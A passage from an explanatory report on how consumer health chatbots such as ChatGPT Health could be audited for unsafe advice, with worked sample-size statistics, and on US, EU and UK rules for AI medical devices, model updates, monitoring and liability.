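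This is only somewhat reassuring about the many studies that used the API. The Duke team recorded which levels of care an answer mentioned, not which one it recommended. GPT-5.4's answers mentioned about four of the five levels on average, so two answers could look almost identical on this measure even if one recommended going to hospital and the other recommended waiting. Nobody graded the answers for accuracy or safety, and GPT-5.4 was also used to extract their clinical content. Small changes in a test can greatly change how urgent the advice is, as the Macquarie team found when it changed only the answer format.

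### Memory and connected records

The Duke team compared the simplest possible conversations, but a regular user may have months of saved memories, personal instructions and a connected medical record, any of which can change the advice. Pu, Chang and colleagues point to the lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism, which alleges that ChatGPT adapted its health advice to the man's religion. Researchers can't recreate such a case through the ordinary API, because it doesn't include the app's memory.

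Outside researchers could try to set up a test account by hand, but ChatGPT's memory makes tests hard to repeat. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can create memories from health conversations, so the account may have changed after the first question about chest pain, and the second run isn't a true repeat. Temporary Chat avoids this by leaving out memory, but memory is what the researcher wants to study. Temporary Chat wasn't available in ChatGPT Health when the Duke team ran its tests, so the team deleted each conversation as soon as they had copied the answer.

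Connected medical records also make chatbots harder to test. The records come from real hospital portals, which invented patients don't have. Volunteers can connect their own records, but then other researchers can't repeat the test without access to private medical data. By default, ChatGPT also asks for permission before it uses a record, and users can approve each request or allow them all. The same person can therefore get some answers that use the record and others that don't.

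The number of combinations also grows quickly. Fifty questions with three runs each give 150 answers. Testing them with and without a record, with three kinds of memory and on two subscription plans would take 1,800 answers, and a new model would make them all out of date. GPT-5.4 was no longer available in ChatGPT by August, so the Duke team could test Health only with GPT-5.3.

The team wants regulators to require makers of consumer health AI to provide an API that reproduces what consumers get, so that researchers can run large, repeatable tests. Otherwise, they argue, it will be left to the companies that sell these products to assess them. The demand is reasonable, since only the company can supply the hidden instructions, memory system and filters that surround the model. To cover the cases that worry the team most, the API would also have to accept invented records and prepared memories,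 and let researchers reset an account to the same state before every run.

Such an API could come to give different answers from the app, either by accident or because the company gives auditors better answers than it gives customers. Researchers could check for this with little effort by typing a random sample of their questions into ordinary accounts and comparing the answers, much as the Duke team did.

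### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose physicians read 300 answers and find none that is unsafe. If the true rate of unsafe answers is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the audit can't exclude a rate of nearly one in a hundred. In general, when *n* independent answers contain no unsafe one, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence is

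$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last column of the table applies that limit to the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, as if each got one answer:

| Answers checked, none unsafe | The true rate could still be | People given an unsafe answer each week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 17 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
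| 300,000 | 0.001% | 3,000 |

These are upper limits, and the real numbers may be far lower. Most people who get an unsafe answer come to no harm, because they ignore it or have nothing serious. But even a rate of one in 100,000, which no published audit could detect, would affect about 3,000 people a week. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take 300,000 safe answers in a row. A physician spending five minutes on each would need 25,000 hours to read them, or about 14 years of full-time work.

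Repeated runs don't help as much as their number suggests. If 100 questions are each asked three times, and a model that gets a question right usually gets it right again, the 300 answers contain much less information than 300 different questions. With a correlation of 0.8 between runs, they are worth about

$$\frac{300}{1 + (3 - 1) \times 0.8} \approx 115$$

independent answers, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 2.6%. The 52% figure from Mount Sinai, with 64 answers about two invented patients, is an extreme case of the same problem.

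Auditors can test fewer questions by concentrating on those where a mistake would be dangerous. Suppose 1% of health questions describe an emergency, and all the seriously unsafe answers are to those questions. If one in 100,000 answers overall is seriously unsafe, the rate among emergencies is one in 1,000, and 3,000 different emergency questions would be enough to test for it. But auditors have to know which questions carry that risk, and testing only emergencies would miss cases like that of the man who replaced his table salt with bromide.

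Automated graders can help too, as long as physicians also check some of the answers the grader passes. Suppose a grader screens 100,000 answers and flags 2,000, and physicians find that 200 of those are unsafe. They then read 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged answers and find none that are unsafe. By the formula above, up to 0.3% of the unflagged answers, or about 290, could still be unsafe. The true total is therefore between 200 and about 490, and the physicians have read 3,000 answers instead of 100,000. Without the unflagged sample, they couldn't estimate how many unsafe answers the grader had missed. Screening would save hardly any reading when checking for omissions, where the Johns Hopkins graders did little better than chance.

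### What a recurring audit would contain

No single test covers both rare dangers and everyday mistakes, so a sound audit needs several parts of different sizes. This design would be within reach of a company with hundreds of millions of users, or of a regulator that charged companies for it:

| Part | Size | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Different high-risk questions, each asked once | 3,000 | If none is unsafe, a rate below about 0.1% on similar questions |
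| Everyday questions in patients' own words, each asked three times | 300 | An error rate of around 10% to within 3 or 4 points, and how often the advice changes |
| Long conversations with invented patients, with records and memories | 300 | If none goes seriously wrong, a failure rate below about 1% |
| Questions typed into ordinary accounts | 100 | Whether the researchers' access gives roughly the same answers as the app |
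| People assigned at random to the chatbot or their usual sources | 1,200 | Whether the chatbot changes the share of correct decisions by about 8 points or more |

The first four parts should run every three months and after any major change to the model, filters or search. The trial with people is the only part that measures what users do with the advice, but it is slower and more expensive, so running it once a year is more realistic than running it for every release.

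As in a developer's own tests before a release, some questions should stay the same each time and the rest should be new and secret. The auditors should publish their definitions of an unsafe answer, an omission and the correct level of urgency before they see any answers. At least two physicians should read every high-risk answer without knowing which model wrote it. At five minutes each, these readings would take 500 hours for the first part. Automated graders can handle the everyday questions if physicians write the rubrics and check a random sample of the grades.

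Auditors should publish the model, date, access mode and settings they used, and the number of answers behind every percentage. They should report false statements, omissions and wrong advice about how urgently to seek care separately. They need a guarantee that they can publish unfavourable results. The company should keep the tested version available long enough for someone else to repeat the work.

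## What the law requires of accuracy, updates and monitoring

No US federal law requires the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to run audits like these, to reach a set level of accuracy on health questions, or to tell anyone when an update makes its advice worse. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose such requirements on medical devices, but it doesn't currently treat ChatGPT, Claude and similar products as devices. Whether a product counts as a device depends mainly on what the company says it is for, and much less on how people use it.

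### When health software becomes a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. FDA judges that intent from the maker's claims, advertising and instructions, whatever technology the software uses. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a statement quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared.

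In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, through section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, some software that stores or displays health records, and some that makes recommendations to clinicians, provided they can check the basis for a recommendation themselves. Congress made no matching exclusion for software that makes recommendations to patients.

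The same kind of product can therefore fall on either side of the line:

| Product | Probably not a device | Probably a device |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom chatbot | A general chatbot that explains common causes of chest pain, from a company that says it isn't for diagnosis | A chatbot sold to tell people whether their chest pain is a heart attack |
| Record explainer | Shows a cholesterol result and explains what the term means | Uses the result to diagnose a disease or change a drug dose |
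| Wearable alert | "You slept less than usual this week" | "Your heart rhythm shows signs of atrial fibrillation" |

Even some products in the last column may escape review. FDA has long said that it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. It wrote that policy for simple checklists, and a chatbot that interviews someone about their asthma and tells them to wait until morning does much more than that.

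On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision-support software. Under the wellness guidance, a non-invasive wearable can estimate a measure such as blood pressure without FDA review if its maker offers the figure only for wellness. The product may suggest that a user with an unusual reading see a professional, but it can't name a disease or recommend treatment. A wellness estimate can look the same on a phone as a reading from a reviewed device, so a user may not notice the difference.

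The decision-support guidance matters less to patients. Under it, FDA considers whether software supports or replaces a clinician's judgment, and whether the clinician can review the reasons for a recommendation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA also relaxed its position on software that gives clinicians a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. Neither document brought general-purpose chatbots under review.

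Products that the FDA regulates can also include generative AI features. The diabetes company Dexcom added one to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature didn't need a premarket submission, MedTech Dive reports. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

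The statements by OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon that their products aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment therefore have a legal purpose. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue that people's everyday use of chatbots complicates the idea of "intended use". They were writing about emotional support, but the same is true of symptoms, which many people ask chatbots to explain. OpenAI also publicises how often its models correctly recommend emergency care, which is in tension with its statement that the product isn't for diagnosis.

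Accounts differ on whether FDA has authorised any generative device. The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was generative. Innolitics says FDA cleared a function built on a language model, made by UpDoc, on December 23, 2025. By its account, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the treatment advice. That may be why the department doesn't count it as generative.

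### Getting future updates approved in advance

A company that sells a medical device usually needs new permission from FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get permission for specified future changes when FDA first reviews the device. FDA authorised the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

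A plan describes the changes, sets out how the company will make and test them, and assesses their likely benefits and risks. Suppose an app estimates the chance that a person with asthma will need a hospital stay within a year, and uses a language model from another company to explain the result. The maker wants to recalibrate the score every year and to replace the language model when a better one comes out:

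| Part of the plan | Yearly recalibration | New language model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | Only the intercept changes, and nobody's odds move by more than 30% | The vendor's next version, which may differ in ways the maker doesn't know |
| Test protocol | On 5,000 recent patients not used for the correction, hospital stays must be within 10% of the number predicted | Old and new versions answer the same questions several times, and physicians read every newly wrong answer |
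| Impact assessment | Counts the people whose advice changes because their score crosses a threshold | Lists known risks, but new errors may appear on subjects nobody tested |

These limits are invented, but they show why recalibration suits this kind of plan. The maker can describe the change with one number, and FDA can judge the worst case in advance. If the correction needs to change the odds by 50%, the plan doesn't cover it, and the maker has to investigate and probably make a new submission.

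The plan should also state the size of the test sample. If 8% of patients need a hospital stay, a sample of 5,000 will include about 400 who do, and a perfectly calibrated score would miss the 10% limit by chance only about one time in twenty. With 500 patients, about 40 of whom need a stay, it would miss the limit about half the time. The maker would then be tempted to keep testing until a version passed, unless the protocol forbade it.

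Replacing the language model is harder because the changes can't be summarized in a single number. A new version could explain risk more clearly but be less likely to mention that a blue inhaler has stopped working. The chatbot's maker also doesn't control when the model is replaced, and the vendor may alter the model without renaming it. Keeping a fixed version only delays the problem until the vendor withdraws that version.

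Covington notes that FDA has asked how device makers should detect and respond to such changes, and that the agency raises contracts and technical controls as possibilities. In 2024, Innolitics proposed to the agency that makers rerun a performance test every night. The test could catch an unannounced change quickly, but only if the change affected answers to the test questions, and it would have to allow for ordinary variation between runs.

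Another idea is a voluntary master file, in which a language model's developer gives FDA confidential information that device makers can cite. The file could cover training data, known failures on health questions and a commitment to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. FDA acknowledges that model companies have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A large chatbot company earns little from a small asthma app, so the app's maker may be unable to negotiate notice of updates.

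A plan for replacing the model would work best where the model has a narrow job. If tested code calculates the asthma score and selects the advice, the language model only has to put both into words. The maker can then check automatically that every number and instruction appears correctly in the text, which isn't possible with an open conversation about symptoms.

### What FDA proposed in August 2026

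On August 18, 2026, FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The paper changes no rules. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces it, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could take years, as the main guidance did after FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019.

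The paper rates the risk of a software function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence run from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information and the patient decides.

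FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk rating. Nearly all the answers that Reis and colleagues tested already contained such advice. FDA would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end by telling the person what to do. It would count needless referrals as a harm, as well as missed emergencies, so a company couldn't pass by having its chatbot send everyone to hospital.

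FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to testing devices before sale, similar to how doctors are evaluated, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Nobody can test every message a patient might type, just as doctors can't be tested on every possible patient before they qualify. The device would first be tested on large sets of prepared cases, which FDA calls benchmarking. The assessment has ten elements, which cover abilities such as recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses, admitting uncertainty and giving consistent answers across repeated runs and different dialects.

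The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might test the device on past patients' messages, run it alongside real care without showing anyone its answers, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases. Some devices would need a study that follows patients forward in time, but FDA says not all would. The failure of simulated patients in the Oxford trial is a reason to be careful, because a patient-facing product that skipped the study with people could pass every other test and still not help them.

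The FDA wants to evaluate the finished product as people will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This would fill a gap that outside researchers can't, since the Duke team found that answers from the app differed considerably from those from the programming interface. Language models could do some of the grading if they were independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. But independence wouldn't be enough, because the Johns Hopkins graders were independent of the answers they graded and still barely detected omissions.

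### Trading early evidence for later monitoring

The most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The maker would periodically repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small company. Its clients would save money by avoiding such studies, but its point about versions is sound.

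Random reviews of a chatbot's answers can take months to find a rare but dangerous error. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a rate that a benchmark of 3,000 questions would probably miss. If the chatbot answers a million health questions a week and clinicians review a random 1,000 of the answers, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous one in a given week. They would need about 30 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then users would have received about 3,000 dangerous answers. To rely safely on monitoring, the maker would have to sample the riskiest conversations much more heavily and give patients an easy way to report harm.

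Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that US quality rules require a maker to verify a device again after a design change, but a generative product's performance may drift even when its design hasn't changed. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority. The FDA has said that data collected after approval could make up for uncertainty at approval, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

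A pilot programme called TEMPO already tests a version of the idea. Companies in it collect real-world data while exempt from the usual premarket requirements. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

### What the comments disagree about

RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments. Businesses, clinicians and patients disagree most about who should have to show that a product is safe.

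The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Otherwise, two reviewers could rate the same chatbot differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries, which would encourage companies to design products that fall just below a line. It wants FDA to decide whether a function is a device before rating its risk, and to test specific tasks instead of a general "competency" that might imply human-like skill. These requests are reasonable, and testing specific tasks would make the results easier for patients to understand.

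The Chamber is less convincing when it urges FDA not to presume that patient use makes a product riskier. The Chamber is right that preparing someone for a future appointment is less risky than telling them to change a dose now. But FDA is concerned that patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer, and the Oxford trial supports that concern. A company that thinks its users can do better could test them to show it.

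Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but when someone uses a chatbot at home, no clinician is present to take responsibility. Responsibility is harder to assign in a hospital, because its staff choose the settings and decide how to use the answers. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working and that hospitals should vet them, but that vendors don't always do their part.

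Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants FDA to increase oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Opinions were similarly split in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices. Patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies preferred the existing rules, according to Healthcare Dive.

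Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's work. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, but a chatbot that examines, advises and prescribes resembles both a doctor and a product.

### Updates and monitoring in Europe and Britain

European and British law also classify software by its intended medical purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot can stay outside their device rules in much the same way. For software that is a device, the main differences are in who checks updates and how often the maker has to report:

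| | Significant updates | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New FDA submission, unless an authorised change plan covers the update | Makers report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days; FDA can require further study of some devices |
| European Union | Approval from an independent "notified body" for most medical software | A monitoring plan, regular safety reports, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days at most |
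| Great Britain | Approval from an approved body for higher-risk software; makers of the lowest-risk class certify their own | Duties similar to the EU's since June 2025 |

The EU's device rules place most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs outside assessment. Britain still uses older categories, under which more software counts as low-risk. A symptom checker could therefore need outside assessment in Germany but only the maker's own declaration in England. In 2023, Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, published principles for change control plans jointly with the FDA and Health Canada.

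The EU's AI Act also requires makers of devices that need outside assessment to state their AI system's accuracy in its instructions, keep that accuracy at an appropriate level throughout the system's life, and collect data on how it performs. A system that continues to learn can change without a new assessment if the maker specified the changes and the assessor reviewed them at the initial assessment. This resembles an American change control plan, and has the same weakness when another company supplies the language model. The requirements were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has moved to postpone them by a year.

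The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. It doesn't set an accuracy standard for health answers from a general-purpose chatbot.

### State laws on chatbots that pose as clinicians

US states have acted faster than Congress, mainly against chatbots that present themselves as professionals. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from using titles, letters or phrases that suggest a licensed professional is giving the advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce it.

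In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Violators can be fined up to $10,000. Nevada has also barred companies from offering AI programmed to provide mental health care as a professional would.

These laws barely regulate accuracy. They address a real deception, since people may well trust "Dr. Emma" more than a chatbot with a product name. But under California's law, a chatbot that introduces itself as AI could tell someone with a failing inhaler to wait until Monday, while even perfect advice would be illegal if the chatbot gave it under a doctor's title.

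### What remains unregulated, and what lawsuits could add

No agency in the United States reviews a general-purpose chatbot's health answers before release, approves model changes or collects mandatory reports of injuries. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes false claims about accuracy, but it has little to check if the company publishes no error rate. Companies can also choose whether to give outside auditors access.

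Injured users can still sue, as three sets of plaintiffs did against OpenAI in 2026. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over chat logs, internal test results and records of what it knew before an update. A plaintiff might show, for example, that a company released a new model even though its own tests had found it worse at recognising lung clots, which no regulator currently has a routine way to learn.

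American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer is a defective product, protected speech or a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the companion chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Plaintiffs have to prove that the advice caused the injury, which is difficult if the person was already avoiding doctors. Cases reach court years after the injury, often when the company has already withdrawn the model.

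Companies that stay outside FDA's rules also miss out on a legal protection. Federal law blocks many state-law injury claims over devices that have passed the agency's strictest form of premarket review, but this protection doesn't cover unreviewed chatbots. As damages and insurance costs rise, some companies may come to prefer FDA review to the risk of jury trials.

Such claims will become easier in the EU from December 9, 2026, when member states must apply a new product liability directive that expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, and a maker can be liable for defects introduced by updates under its control. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

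The directive doesn't treat information by itself as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. The patient's lawyers would reply that the product's function is to generate advice, and that it generated this advice for one person from that person's own symptoms.
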